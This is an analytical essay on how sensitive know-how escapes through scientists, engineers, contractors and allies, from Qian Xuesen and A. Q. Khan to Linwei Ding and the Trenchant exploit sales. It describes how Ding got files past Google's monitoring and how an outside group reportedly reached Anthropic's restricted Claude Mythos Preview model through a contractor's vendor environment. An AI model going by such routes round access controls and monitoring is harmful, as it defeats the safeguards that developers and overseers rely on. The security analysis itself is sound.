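American security controls helped to push the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen into taking his know-how to China. Iris Chang tells the story in her biography *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995). Qian came to the United States from China in 1935, became a leading aerodynamicist at the California Institute of Technology, and helped to found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 the US military sent him to Germany to question Hitler's rocket engineers. In 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance, alleging that he had been a Communist, which he denied. He could no longer do much of his work, and decided to go back to China.

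Officials then refused to let him go. Customs agents seized his papers, and the immigration service locked him up for two weeks. It also ordered his deportation as a Communist, while other parts of the government insisted he knew too much to leave. As a compromise, the government held him in Los Angeles for five years, until his classified knowledge was out of date. He sailed in September 1955, after negotiations in which China released captured American airmen.

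The wait probably protected secrets as intended, because rocket designs changed quickly in the early 1950s. But China had little use for the details of a 1950 American missile. It needed somebody who could plan a research programme, set up laboratories and train young engineers, and Qian could still do all of this. He took charge of China's new missile institute in 1956, and ten years later the country fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead.

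Qian deserves only part of the credit for China's missile programme. The Soviet Union supplied missiles, drawings and advisers until 1960, China's first ballistic missile was a copy of a Soviet one, and other scientists had also returned from the West. Even so, the American decision to deport him is hard to defend. Dan Kimball, a former Navy secretary who had tried to keep him, called it the stupidest thing the country ever did. Qian might have spent his career in California, but instead he built up a rival's missile programme.

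### Chip engineers

Liang Mong-song is the most prominent engineer to have carried advanced chipmaking from one company to another. He spent about 17 years at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in making chips for other firms, and left in 2009. He taught at a South Korean university and joined Samsung in 2011, after his agreement not to work for a competitor had expired. TSMC sued, arguing that he could hardly do the new job without using its secrets. Taiwanese courts largely agreed, and barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. By then Samsung was already mass-producing its 14-nanometre chips, slightly ahead of TSMC's equivalent. (Smaller numbers denote newer generations.)

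The order expired, and in 2017 Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which had been struggling with its 28-nanometre process. Two years later SMIC began producing 14-nanometre chips, and in 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights found that it had made a 7-nanometre chip, about four years after TSMC began volume production at that level. In a letter that became public in 2020, Liang said his team had done in under three years what took other companies ten or more. He was quarrelling with his board and threatening to resign at the time, so he had reason to boast. He also credited more than 2,000 engineers, and SMIC was using some of the best foreign equipment available. But SMIC had owned good equipment before he came, so he and the people he brought with him probably saved it some years.

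The machines that print the finest chip patterns use extreme-ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. The Dutch government has never allowed one to go to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers. The recruits included recently retired engineers of Chinese origin, and at least one of them received an identity card in a false name. Signing bonuses for experts from abroad ran from about $420,000 to $700,000. ASML told Reuters that it guards its trade secrets carefully, but European privacy law limits how far it can track former employees.

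The prototype could generate the right kind of light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for one was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. These details come from anonymous sources inside a secret programme and could be wrong in either direction, but they are consistent with the history of the bomb. ASML's engineers know how to assemble the machine, but the mirrors come from the German firm Zeiss, whose methods they never learned, and Reuters named the optics as one of the main obstacles. ASML needed about 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips, so China would still be much faster if it met the 2030 date.

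### The American rule on helping Chinese chipmakers

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department tried to control this kind of help directly. It barred "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States, from supporting without a licence the development or production of advanced chips at Chinese plants. Earlier dual-use controls had mostly applied to technology, but this rule covered US persons even if they used no American technology.

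Within days, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule, and American equipment makers pulled their staff out of YMTC, a leading Chinese maker of memory chips. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. These Americans had to choose between their jobs and their citizenship, and some resigned or changed roles. Gerald Yin, the founder of the equipment maker AMEC, stayed, and the company's later filings list him as a Chinese citizen.

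No public count shows how many people left or how many gave up their citizenship. The department soon explained that the rule did not cover clerical staff, and in 2023 it exempted Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or in listed allied countries. Without that exemption, an American at ASML would have been less useful to the company than a Dutch colleague. The rule probably did the most damage at the start, when plants lost people who kept complicated machines running. However, it does not restrict Dutch, Korean or Taiwanese engineers, and as far as is known, the people who mattered most in the Shenzhen and SMIC cases were not Americans.

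### Linwei Ding and the law on AI secrets

The most important prosecution in AI is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. His work gave him access to details of the company's AI supercomputers, including its custom chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. He became a US permanent resident in 2021, so the deemed-export rule for dual-use technology no longer applied to him.

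In May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account. According to the indictment, he copied their contents into a note-taking application and converted the notes to PDFs, which got them past Google's monitoring. Soon afterwards a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, offered to make him chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, while still employed by Google. An intern scanned his badge at the office so that he appeared to be there. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that advertised experience with Google's ten-thousand-card computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

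A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of such proof, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Ding had applied to a Chinese government talent programme only in late 2023, after the period the charges covered. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him on the remaining counts to one day less than a year in prison. The judge said the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what Ding had done, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding must also pay Google more than $189,000 and a fine of $25,000, as Business Today's *Ex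 Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports. He is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

The prosecution succeeded because Ding took more than 2,000 pages of files and kept them in a cloud account. Without that evidence, prosecutors would have had little to charge him with, although he would still have had the experience that Zhisuan advertised. More senior people have moved to Chinese companies openly. Wu Yonghui left a top research post at Google in 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist. American law does not generally forbid such moves. Either man probably knows more about training large models than anyone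 could learn from Ding's files, though nobody outside the companies can measure this.

China also worries that its experts will take know-how abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Holding passports is a stronger control than any in the American system, but it also prevents much of the contact with foreign colleagues that researchers would learn from.

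### Whether excluding foreigners helps

Because people carry know-how with them, a government could refuse to train or employ people from rival countries. The Stop CCP VISAS Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would end visas for all Chinese students. Its supporters point to a 2017 Chinese law that obliges citizens to assist the intelligence services, and to the pressure Beijing can put on relatives at home. An American licensing order in June 2026 was a milder form of exclusion. It restricted Anthropic's most advanced models and also covered foreign nationals inside the United States (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

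The obvious reply is that American AI depends on these people. In a study of papers from a leading AI conference in 2022, the think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of the top researchers working at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. The place of a first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and conference papers leave out much of the work companies do in private. But company staff lists give a similar impression. When Meta announced its new "superintelligence" laboratory in 2025, all 11 researchers it named had been born abroad, seven in China.

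Most Chinese researchers who come to the United States stay. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 90 percent of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015 were still in the United States in 2017. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

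Suppose American laboratories employ 1,000 top researchers, 380 of them from China, and a tenth of those 380 eventually go home. Excluding the Chinese researchers would stop 38 people from leaving with what they had learned. But the laboratories would also lose the 342 who would have stayed, and all 380 would be available to Chinese employers from the start, though with less training. Exclusion would benefit the United States only if each returning researcher did several times as much for China as each of the others does for the United States.

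That is possible, because such people vary greatly in value. Qian and Liang each mattered more than hundreds of ordinary engineers. But the same is true of some of the people who stay, and nobody could have picked out Qian in 1935. Some historical evidence also supports the critics of exclusion. The economist Fabian Waldinger compared German university departments that lost scientists to the Nazi dismissals with departments whose buildings were bombed. The bombed departments recovered within a couple of decades, while those that lost scientists were still producing less research nearly half a century later. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger estimated that American patenting rose by about 31 percent in the fields of chemistry that the émigrés had joined.

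Suspicion can also drive away people who have not been excluded. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. Several of its cases against academics failed. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 American university scientists of Chinese descent and reported in 2023 that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Scientists who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond, and thinking about leaving is a much smaller step than leaving.

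The case against a blanket ban therefore looks strong, at least for research. The case against narrow limits on who can open the most sensitive files is weaker, because they would have hindered Ding without keeping anybody out of the country. Such limits have the usual drawback of dividing staff into compartments, but a company can apply them to employees of every nationality.

The case for excluding Chinese students also weakens as China trains more of its own researchers. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had ever studied or worked at an American institution. That quarter may have contributed more than their share, since the study counted careers and not contributions. But a ban on Chinese students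 would not have affected most of the people who built DeepSeek's models.

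## Contractors and suppliers with inside access

Many of the people who can build or operate a state's most sensitive equipment work for outside organisations. The United States relied on contractors even for the atomic bomb. The University of California ran Los Alamos, and the chemical company DuPont built and operated the reactors that made most of the plutonium. Governments hire these organisations because they already have the skills, and often because their civilian business keeps those skills in use. A state that wanted its own toolmakers, metallurgists and programmers would have to train them for years and then find them enough work.

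Each firm brings in people the state did not choose and computers the state does not run. The government can require clearances and inspect the premises, but the firm decides who works in which office and may not notice when somebody copies a file. The firm also has to make money, and it loses a sale when it turns down a foreign buyer, whereas a defence ministry loses little by refusing.

The main contractor hires subcontractors, which hire their own. Lockheed Martin counts more than 1,900 suppliers for the F-35. In 2022 the Pentagon stopped accepting the aircraft for about a month because a magnet in it contained a Chinese alloy that came through a supplier several levels below Lockheed. The Pentagon said the magnet posed no security risk, but it had been buying the aircraft for years without knowing about the alloy.

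### A. Q. Khan at a Urenco subcontractor

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop the gas centrifuge together, and their joint company, Urenco, enriched uranium for power stations. Its Dutch plant was at Almelo. According to the Dutch anti-arms-trade group Stop Wapenhandel, the main subcontractor to the Dutch programme was FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory owned by the engineering group Stork. In 1972 FDO hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in West Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium.

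The Dutch security service cleared Khan for limited access. He had lived in Europe for years and seemed to be settling in the Netherlands. But FDO needed a metallurgist who read German, and his work soon went beyond those limits. He visited Almelo shortly after he started, and in late 1974 he spent more than two weeks there translating German documents about a newer centrifuge. A colleague, the photographer Frits Veerman, later said he had warned his superiors about Khan and that they did not want to hear it. FDO moved Khan away from centrifuge work in October 1975. That December he went to Pakistan on holiday and did not come back.

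Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), a Dutch website about nuclear power, reported that in January 2005 the Dutch radio programme Argos quoted secret passages from a 1979 government inquiry. The inquiry had concluded that Khan was able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge FDO held. For decades, people had usually assumed that he took outdated designs from Almelo. FDO had also developed manufacturing techniques for the centrifuge programme, probably including those for the 4M, a very advanced machine at the time. The government had kept this from parliament for 25 years.

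Parliament received a much vaguer version of the inquiry. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* quotes its finding that investigators could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or given it to a foreign power, although they thought it plausible that Pakistan had gained through him. The two versions are compatible, since the secret one describes what Khan could have copied and the public one describes what investigators could prove. The secret version is more worrying because a firm that works out how to make the parts holds manufacturing know-how, which was the Bucy Report's top priority for protection.

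Khan had also learned which European firms made what. In 1976 Van Doorne Transmissie, a company in Tilburg, supplied Pakistan with 6,200 steel tubes suitable for centrifuges, according to a cable in the US Department of State's *The Khan Affair*. The Dutch government's report had mentioned the tubes but not the supplier, which a law student identified in his university's newspaper.

In one cable held by the US Department of State, Dutch officials assured American diplomats that policing the firms that handled controlled nuclear items was fairly easy because there were so few. In another, they admitted that they could not control engineering advice to a foreign nuclear plant unless the knowledge was classified or the firm had links to the Dutch centrifuge programme. An engineer outside the programme could therefore legally give Pakistan unclassified advice, even if he knew what the plant was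 for. *A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology* (Boer, van der Keur and colleagues, 2004), a report for Greenpeace, blames security problems and the help, both deliberate and unwitting, of Khan's former teachers and colleagues.

The main control on Khan was his clearance, and it failed because the Dutch state relied on FDO to enforce the limits. FDO had work to finish, and its staff had little reason to treat a friendly colleague as a spy. The CIA may also have kept the Dutch from stopping him. Ruud Lubbers, a minister at the time and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the agency had asked them not to arrest Khan because it wanted to watch him, but no public document confirms this.

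Britain and West Germany had put technology into the project but had no control over a laboratory in Amsterdam. In January 1980 a British member of parliament asked why the Dutch had taken four years to tell Britain about the breaches. Margaret Thatcher replied that the Dutch inquiry had looked at how far officials understood the significance of what Khan was doing (Hansard, 1980). She had received its report in confidence and would not discuss it.

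A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison, but only for two letters asking a former colleague for details of centrifuge parts. An appeals court overturned the sentence on a technicality. In February 2004 he confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran between 1986 and 1993, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, though he later withdrew the confession. The Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* reported that Dutch ministers had by then acknowledged signs that North Korea and Libya had Urenco-type technology.

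Other countries built centrifuges without the designs Khan copied, so Pakistan could probably have done so too. His copying saved Pakistan an unknown amount of time. Libya had little engineering of its own, and his network offered it something closer to a complete supply of parts and drawings, but Libya still had no working plant when it gave up the programme in 2003.

### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

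In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker half owned by the electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four large milling machines for about $17 million. Each moved its cutting heads along nine axes and could shape ship propellers up to 11 metres across. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that guided the cutting. The companies were selling their own commercial products and had stolen nothing.

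CoCom's rules banned such a sale. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler two-axis machine, which the rules allowed. Kongsberg described its computers in a similar way to the Norwegian authorities. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, where technicians from the two companies helped install them.

The control failed because it depended on the seller's own description. Licensing officials had no practical way to tell from an application whether a machine had two axes or nine, and nobody checked the shipment against the paperwork. In December 1985 Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked for a trading company involved in the deal, wrote to CoCom about it. The Japanese ministry asked Toshiba Machine about the allegation and accepted its denial. Japanese police investigated only in 1987, after the United States had produced more evidence.

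By then it was too late to prosecute the main shipments, and the charges covered only later exports of parts and software. A Tokyo court fined the company two million yen, about $16,000 at the time, and gave two executives suspended sentences. The political reaction was far stronger. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and Norway wound up Kongsberg's trading company. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and the Kongsberg trading company for three years.

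Americans were angry over the claim that the machines had made Soviet submarines harder to hear. A propeller is noisy when the pressure on its blades falls so low that bubbles form in the water and then collapse. More precisely shaped blades can turn faster before this happens. Some members of Congress estimated that regaining the American advantage would cost up to $30 billion.

The dates do not fit this claim well. The Soviet Victor III submarine, already quieter than its predecessors, entered service in the late 1970s, before the sale. The much quieter Akula was launched in 1984, when the machines had barely come into use, and its designers must have settled most of its features earlier. Much of a submarine's noise also comes from pumps and gears inside the hull, which a better propeller does not quiet. The Soviet navy had a strong reason to make its submarines quieter, because John Walker,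 an American naval officer who spied for Moscow from the late 1960s until 1985, had revealed how easily the United States was tracking them.

Norwegian police also reported in 1987 that firms in several other Western countries, including France, had sold the Soviet Union comparable machines in the 1970s. The Toshiba machines probably let Soviet yards make good propellers faster and more consistently, which matters to a navy building many submarines. But the $30 billion figure counts the whole improvement as if it came from one sale. The French sales weaken the case for CoCom at least as much as the Japanese one, because they suggest that the West had been supplying this capability for a decade without noticing.

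### Project Raven

The American government itself approved the transfer of skills in Project Raven. From about 2009, CyberPoint, an American company, trained and supported an intelligence agency of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a security partner of the United States. The work included breaking into computers. Many members of CyberPoint's Raven team had worked for American intelligence agencies, and some still held clearances.

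The State Department licensed all of this on conditions that three Raven managers, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, later described in a statement of facts agreed with the US Department of Justice (2021). The 2014 agreement barred the parties from targeting Americans and required the State Department's consent before they passed services or information to anyone else. An American agency also had to approve any presentation on code-breaking or hacking before CyberPoint released it.

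In late 2015 the Emirati government began moving the contract from CyberPoint to a local competitor, DarkMatter. The court papers leave both companies anonymous, but the US Department of State's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023) names them. DarkMatter did not have enough hacking expertise, so it hired the managers of the Raven team at higher pay. The new team worked for the same government in the same building, at the same terminals. CyberPoint and its lawyers warned the three men that they would need a new licence, but none of them applied.

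For two months, CyberPoint and DarkMatter staff worked side by side. CyberPoint repeatedly told its employees not to share controlled information with DarkMatter, but the three managers kept using it and got former colleagues to reveal more, although some of those colleagues protested.

DarkMatter thus acquired a working organisation that could make things CyberPoint had never supplied. In 2016 the team built Karma, a system that could break into smartphones without the owner doing anything. It bought one important component from an American company for about $750,000. A phone update made Karma less effective in September, and in October the team bought a replacement component from another American company, in a package costing more than $1.3 million. The seller told Baier that the replacement fell under EAR99, the category for items that seldom need an export licence. As delivered, neither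 component could collect information from a phone, so the team added that capability. The men admitted to supporting thousands of operations with Karma and its successor.

CyberPoint's licence no longer restricted the work once the client changed supplier. After that, the main control was each American's duty to apply for permission, and the State Department wrote that it would have refused permission for some of the work. The government was also slow. In August 2019, more than three years after the Karma work began, the State Department gave the FBI its formal opinion that the work needed a licence, according to the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*. Reuters had revealed the project that January and reported that its targets included journalists, activists and Americans.

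The three men avoided trial by paying a combined $1.685 million, the amount they had earned from DarkMatter after tax. They also gave up their clearances for good, and the State Department barred Baier from arms-export work for at least three years. A financial penalty equal to the gain is a weak deterrent, because some people who do such work will never get caught. Losing the clearance may well matter more than the money to an intelligence veteran who wants to work for the American government again.

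Whether the State Department should have licensed the project is debatable. A refusal might have delayed the UAE and left it with somewhat worse tools, but would not have denied it the ability to break into phones, because it was also a customer of NSO Group, the Israeli company that sells the Pegasus phone spyware. The licence gave Washington a few years of influence over how the team worked, but DarkMatter then hired the team assembled under it.

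### Peter Williams and Trenchant

Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris, makes exploits, which are code that uses software flaws to get into devices. It sells them only to the US government and selected allies. Peter Williams, an Australian, worked for his country's signals intelligence agency from around 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to Lawfare. He then joined one of the firms that L3Harris bought to create Trenchant, and he became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024.

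Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. The US Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) names the broker as Matrix LLC, trading as Operation Zero, though court papers do not identify it. According to the court's statement of the offence, as reported in Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), he signed a separate contract for each sale under the name John Taylor. The contracts promised him more than $4 million in total, including about $240,000 for the first sale and $2 million for another, and he received at least $1.3 million.

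An exploit stops working when the software's maker fixes the flaw, so the broker's contracts with Williams also covered his help in keeping the code working after the sale. He agreed to provide at least three months of this support at $10,000 a month.

Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet. That protects against outside hackers, but Williams was authorized to use the network. In October 2024 the company learned that a foreign broker was offering part of one of its products. It started an internal inquiry, and Williams oversaw the investigator. The inquiry found no breach of the network, except that a former employee had improperly connected a secure device to the internet. The company also dismissed an employee whom it reportedly suspected of leaking exploits. He denies leaking anything.

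The FBI was also investigating by the time Williams signed his last contract, for $500,000, in June 2025. He delivered the code shortly before an interview with FBI agents. The second of the two counts in the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Information* (2025) covers this sale. Both counts were for theft of trade secrets, which required proof that he meant to benefit someone other than the owner. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended to help a foreign government, the requirement on which the espionage case against Linwei Ding failed.

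Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the company's loss at $35 million, but that figure is a poor guide to the military damage. Williams had kept selling after he recognised some of his own code in use by a South Korean broker. According to MeriTalk, the US Treasury says Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. Nobody has said publicly what any buyer did with them.

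A government agency might not have done better, since Joshua Schulte, who leaked a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools in 2016, was a CIA employee. The clearest weakness of using a contractor here was that the man responsible oversaw the company's internal investigation. The FBI's separate inquiry caught him, but only after he had been selling for more than three years.

### The reported access to Claude Mythos Preview

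In April 2026 Anthropic released its AI model Claude Mythos Preview to only a limited group of organisations, because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small online group had been using the model without permission since the day Anthropic announced it. According to Bloomberg, as relayed by Fortune (2026), one member either worked for an Anthropic contractor or was a contractor himself, which helped the group get in.

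Anthropic's spokesperson confirmed only that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The company also said it had no evidence that the access had affected Anthropic itself, according to The Next Web. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that it could use the model. There is weaker evidence that the group had not used the model for hacking, because that claim came from a single unnamed person.

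These reports contain no evidence that anyone copied the model's weights. If they are accurate, Anthropic could end the group's use of Mythos by closing the route, whereas the Dutch could not take back what Khan had learned. But a hostile group with the same access could have done a lot of damage before Anthropic noticed, and Anthropic may have learned of this group only because its members talked to a journalist.

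### How the risk grows with the number of organisations

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how quickly small risks add up. Suppose that n organisations have access, that each has the same chance p of leaking in any year, and that leaks are independent of one another. The chance that one organisation goes a year without a leak is 1 − p, so the chance that all n go t years without one is (1 − p)^(nt). The table uses p = 1 percent.

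| Organisations with access | No leak in one year | No leak in five years | Time until a leak is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 69 years |
| 10 | 90% | 61% | 7 years |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 17 months |
| 200 | 13% | less than 0.01% | 4 months |

With 200 organisations, a 90 percent chance of no leaks in a given year would require each organisation's yearly risk to be about 0.05 percent, or one leak in 1,900 years. No government could verify that a firm's risk was that low.

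The 1 percent annual risk per firm is an assumption. We cannot get a better estimate from the cases above, because nobody knows how many firms with similar access never leaked, or leaked without anyone finding out. The risk per firm may rise as the list grows if the same few officials have to watch more firms. If it rose to 2 percent at 200 firms, the chance of a year without a leak would fall from 13 percent to about 2 percent.

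Leaks are also correlated, because many firms may use the same cloud provider or staffing agency, or face the same recruiting campaign in the same year. Suppose the yearly risk per firm is 0.5 percent in nine years out of ten and 5.5 percent in the tenth, which still averages 1 percent. The chance that all 200 firms get through a year without a leak then rises from 13 percent to about 33 percent, because leaks are concentrated in the bad years, when about 11 firms would leak. This makes a secret that is lost as soon as one firm leaks more likely to survive a given year, but it is worse if the alliance could have contained one leak and not eleven.

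Differences in risk between firms barely change the overall chance of a leak, but they matter a great deal when a government decides which firms to drop. Suppose 190 of the firms have a yearly risk of 0.5 percent and the other ten have a risk of 10.5 percent, which again averages 1 percent. The chance of no leak is about 13 percent, as before. Removing the ten riskiest firms raises it to 39 percent, while removing ten of the others leaves it at about 13 percent. A government that can identify its weakest suppliers therefore gains far more by dropping them than by dropping the same number at random.

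Risky suppliers are hard to identify. Trenchant had a network cut off from the internet and a manager with a background in allied intelligence, so an inspector would probably have rated it among the safest. Some risky suppliers are also hard to replace. If FDO was the only Dutch laboratory that could work out how to make the centrifuge parts, removing it would have kept Khan away from the centrifuge but also delayed its development.

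## Allies that receive technology and pass it on or build their own

A government cannot drop an ally that hosts its bases or guards a strait as easily as it can drop a supplier it does not trust. An ally may sell the technology it receives to a third country, or a rival's spy may be working on the ally's side of a joint project. Refusing to share the technology avoids both risks, but the ally may then build its own, and the government will have no say in what happens to it.

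### What each side wants

Johnson (1998), in *Seller Beware*, gave the usual American reasons for sharing weapons technology. Joint programmes tie allied forces and industries together, and allies who fight together need compatible equipment. Foreign orders also keep American factories open, which mattered after US arms procurement fell by more than 60 percent between 1985 and 1997. Johnson, a US Air Force officer, saw a tension in American strategy, which relied on having better technology than anyone else but also assumed that the country would fight in coalitions, whose members need much of the same technology.

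Sharing technology also gives the supplier influence. An air force that flies American fighters needs American spare parts for decades, and Washington can withhold them. The ally accepts this because it gets a good aircraft years earlier, and usually for less money, than by developing its own. How many conditions it will accept depends largely on what it could build alone. An ally that would need 20 years to develop a comparable fighter will accept a veto on resale and foreign inspectors in its hangars. Refusing to supply an ally that could develop one in three years delays it by three years at most, after which it can sell its own aircraft to whomever it likes.

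### British jet engines in Soviet fighters

In 1946 Soviet jet fighters used copies of captured German engines, which were weak and wore out quickly. The Soviet Union asked to buy two of the best jet engine models in the world, the Rolls-Royce Nene and the smaller Derwent. The aircraft designer Alexander Yakovlev recalled Stalin asking what kind of fool would sell his secrets. But Britain's Labour government was short of money and wanted Soviet grain and timber, and Stafford Cripps, the trade minister, hoped for good relations with Moscow. Rolls-Royce delivered about 55 engines in 1946 and 1947. Defenders of the sale argued that the engines were no longer secret.

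Britain did not license the Soviet Union to make the Rolls-Royce engines, so Soviet engineers took them apart and copied them. They had to work out for themselves how to make the heat-resistant alloy in the turbine blades. According to a popular story, Soviet visitors to the Rolls-Royce factory collected metal shavings on soft-soled shoes, but the Soviet Union had little need for the shavings because it could take samples from the 55 engines it had. The MiG-15 fighter first flew in December 1947 with a Nene, and production aircraft used the Soviet copy and then an improved version. In November 1950 MiG-15s appeared over Korea, where the F-86 Sabre was the only American fighter that could match them. The Soviet Union later passed the improved engine to China, which began making it in 1956.

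The United States could do little about the sale because the Nene was a British design, over which it had no right of retransfer consent, and CoCom did not yet exist. Rolls-Royce had also licensed the engine to the American firm Pratt & Whitney, whose version powered the US Navy's Panther fighter. In some of the first jet battles over Korea, both sides flew jets powered by descendants of the same engine.

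The sale counts somewhat against the Bucy Report's ranking, which placed product sales without maintenance data among the least effective ways to transfer technology, because the Soviet Union got most of what it needed from the engines themselves. But it already had aircraft-engine factories and experienced designers, and the Nene was a simple engine by later standards. The Soviet designer Arkhip Lyulka also had his own jet engine flying in 1947, though he did not match the Nene's power until about 1950. The British engines may therefore have saved the Soviet Union up to three years, or less if its government would otherwise have put more people on Lyulka's project.

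### Israel's sales to China

In the late 1990s Israel agreed to fit a Russian-built transport aircraft with the Phalcon, an airborne radar that can track aircraft hundreds of kilometres away, and sell the plane to China for about $250 million, with an option to buy more. The United States objected because the aircraft could direct Chinese fighters against American pilots in a war over Taiwan. Israel said the radar contained no American technology, which left Washington without a legal veto, but the chairman of the House subcommittee on foreign aid threatened to withhold $250 million in aid, the price of the aircraft. Prime Minister Ehud Barak cancelled the sale in July 2000, during peace talks at Camp David for which he needed President Clinton's support. Israel later paid China a reported $350 million in compensation.

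China did not get the Israeli radar, but it mounted its own on the same type of aircraft, and the resulting KJ-2000 was in service by about the mid-2000s. India bought the Phalcon with American approval and received its first one in 2009. The cancellation probably delayed China by a few years, and it may have encouraged China to develop a radar industry that no foreign government could cut off.

The next dispute was over the Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. Israel had sold Harpies to China in the 1990s, and in 2004 China sent some back for what Israel called routine maintenance. The Pentagon called the work an upgrade and wanted Israel to keep the drones. The United States suspended Israel's part in the F-35 fighter programme and several other projects, and Pentagon officials refused to deal with the director-general of the Israeli defence ministry.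 In August 2005 Israel agreed to tighter controls, and in 2007 it passed a new export-control law. By then, China had owned the Harpy for about a decade. In 2017 a Chinese company exhibited a drone, the ASN-301, that closely resembles the Harpy.

The claim that Israel gave China the technology of its Lavi fighter is harder to judge. Israel developed the Lavi in the 1980s with American parts and well over a billion dollars of American aid, and cancelled it in August 1987. China began work on its J-10 fighter around the same time, and the two aircraft have a similar layout, with a triangular main wing and small wings in front. In the 1990s the US Office of Naval Intelligence said that China had obtained American technology through the Lavi. The J-10's chief designer, Song Wencong, denied any link and traced the layout to an earlier Chinese project, and Israel denied passing on American technology.

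The J-10 is bigger than the Lavi and uses a Russian engine, so it is not a simple copy. Help with the flight-control software would be more valuable than help with the wing shape, and it would also be invisible to outsiders. The J-10 entered service around 2004, 17 years after Israel cancelled the Lavi, so the project was slow even if Israel helped.

American pressure on Israel stopped one delivery and changed the country's law, but it recovered nothing that China already had. The pressure worked because Israel needed American aid and wanted the F-35. Britain also needed American money in 1946, but Washington attached no conditions about jet engines to its loan.

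### Klaus Fuchs and the British mission

In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec to combine their countries' work on the atomic bomb. They also agreed that neither country would pass information to anyone else, or use the bomb against anyone, without the other's consent. The British scientists who then went to America included Klaus Fuchs, a German Communist refugee who had become a British subject in 1942. He had been spying for Moscow since 1941, when he joined the British bomb project.

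General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, accepted Britain's assurance that the members of its mission had security clearance. MI5, the British security service, had a German police report that described Fuchs as a Communist, but gave it little weight, partly because it came from the Nazis. The Americans were careful about their own staff, but for the British mission they relied on another government's judgement, which they could not easily check. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

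Estimates of the time Fuchs saved the Soviet Union are fairly similar. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that he and three other spies had saved it at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated one to two years. Soviet scientists tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design in September 1951, two years after the copy. That gap is only a rough guide to the time saved, because the scientists learned from building the copy, but it also delayed work on their own design. The programme was also short of uranium, and stolen designs could not speed up mining.

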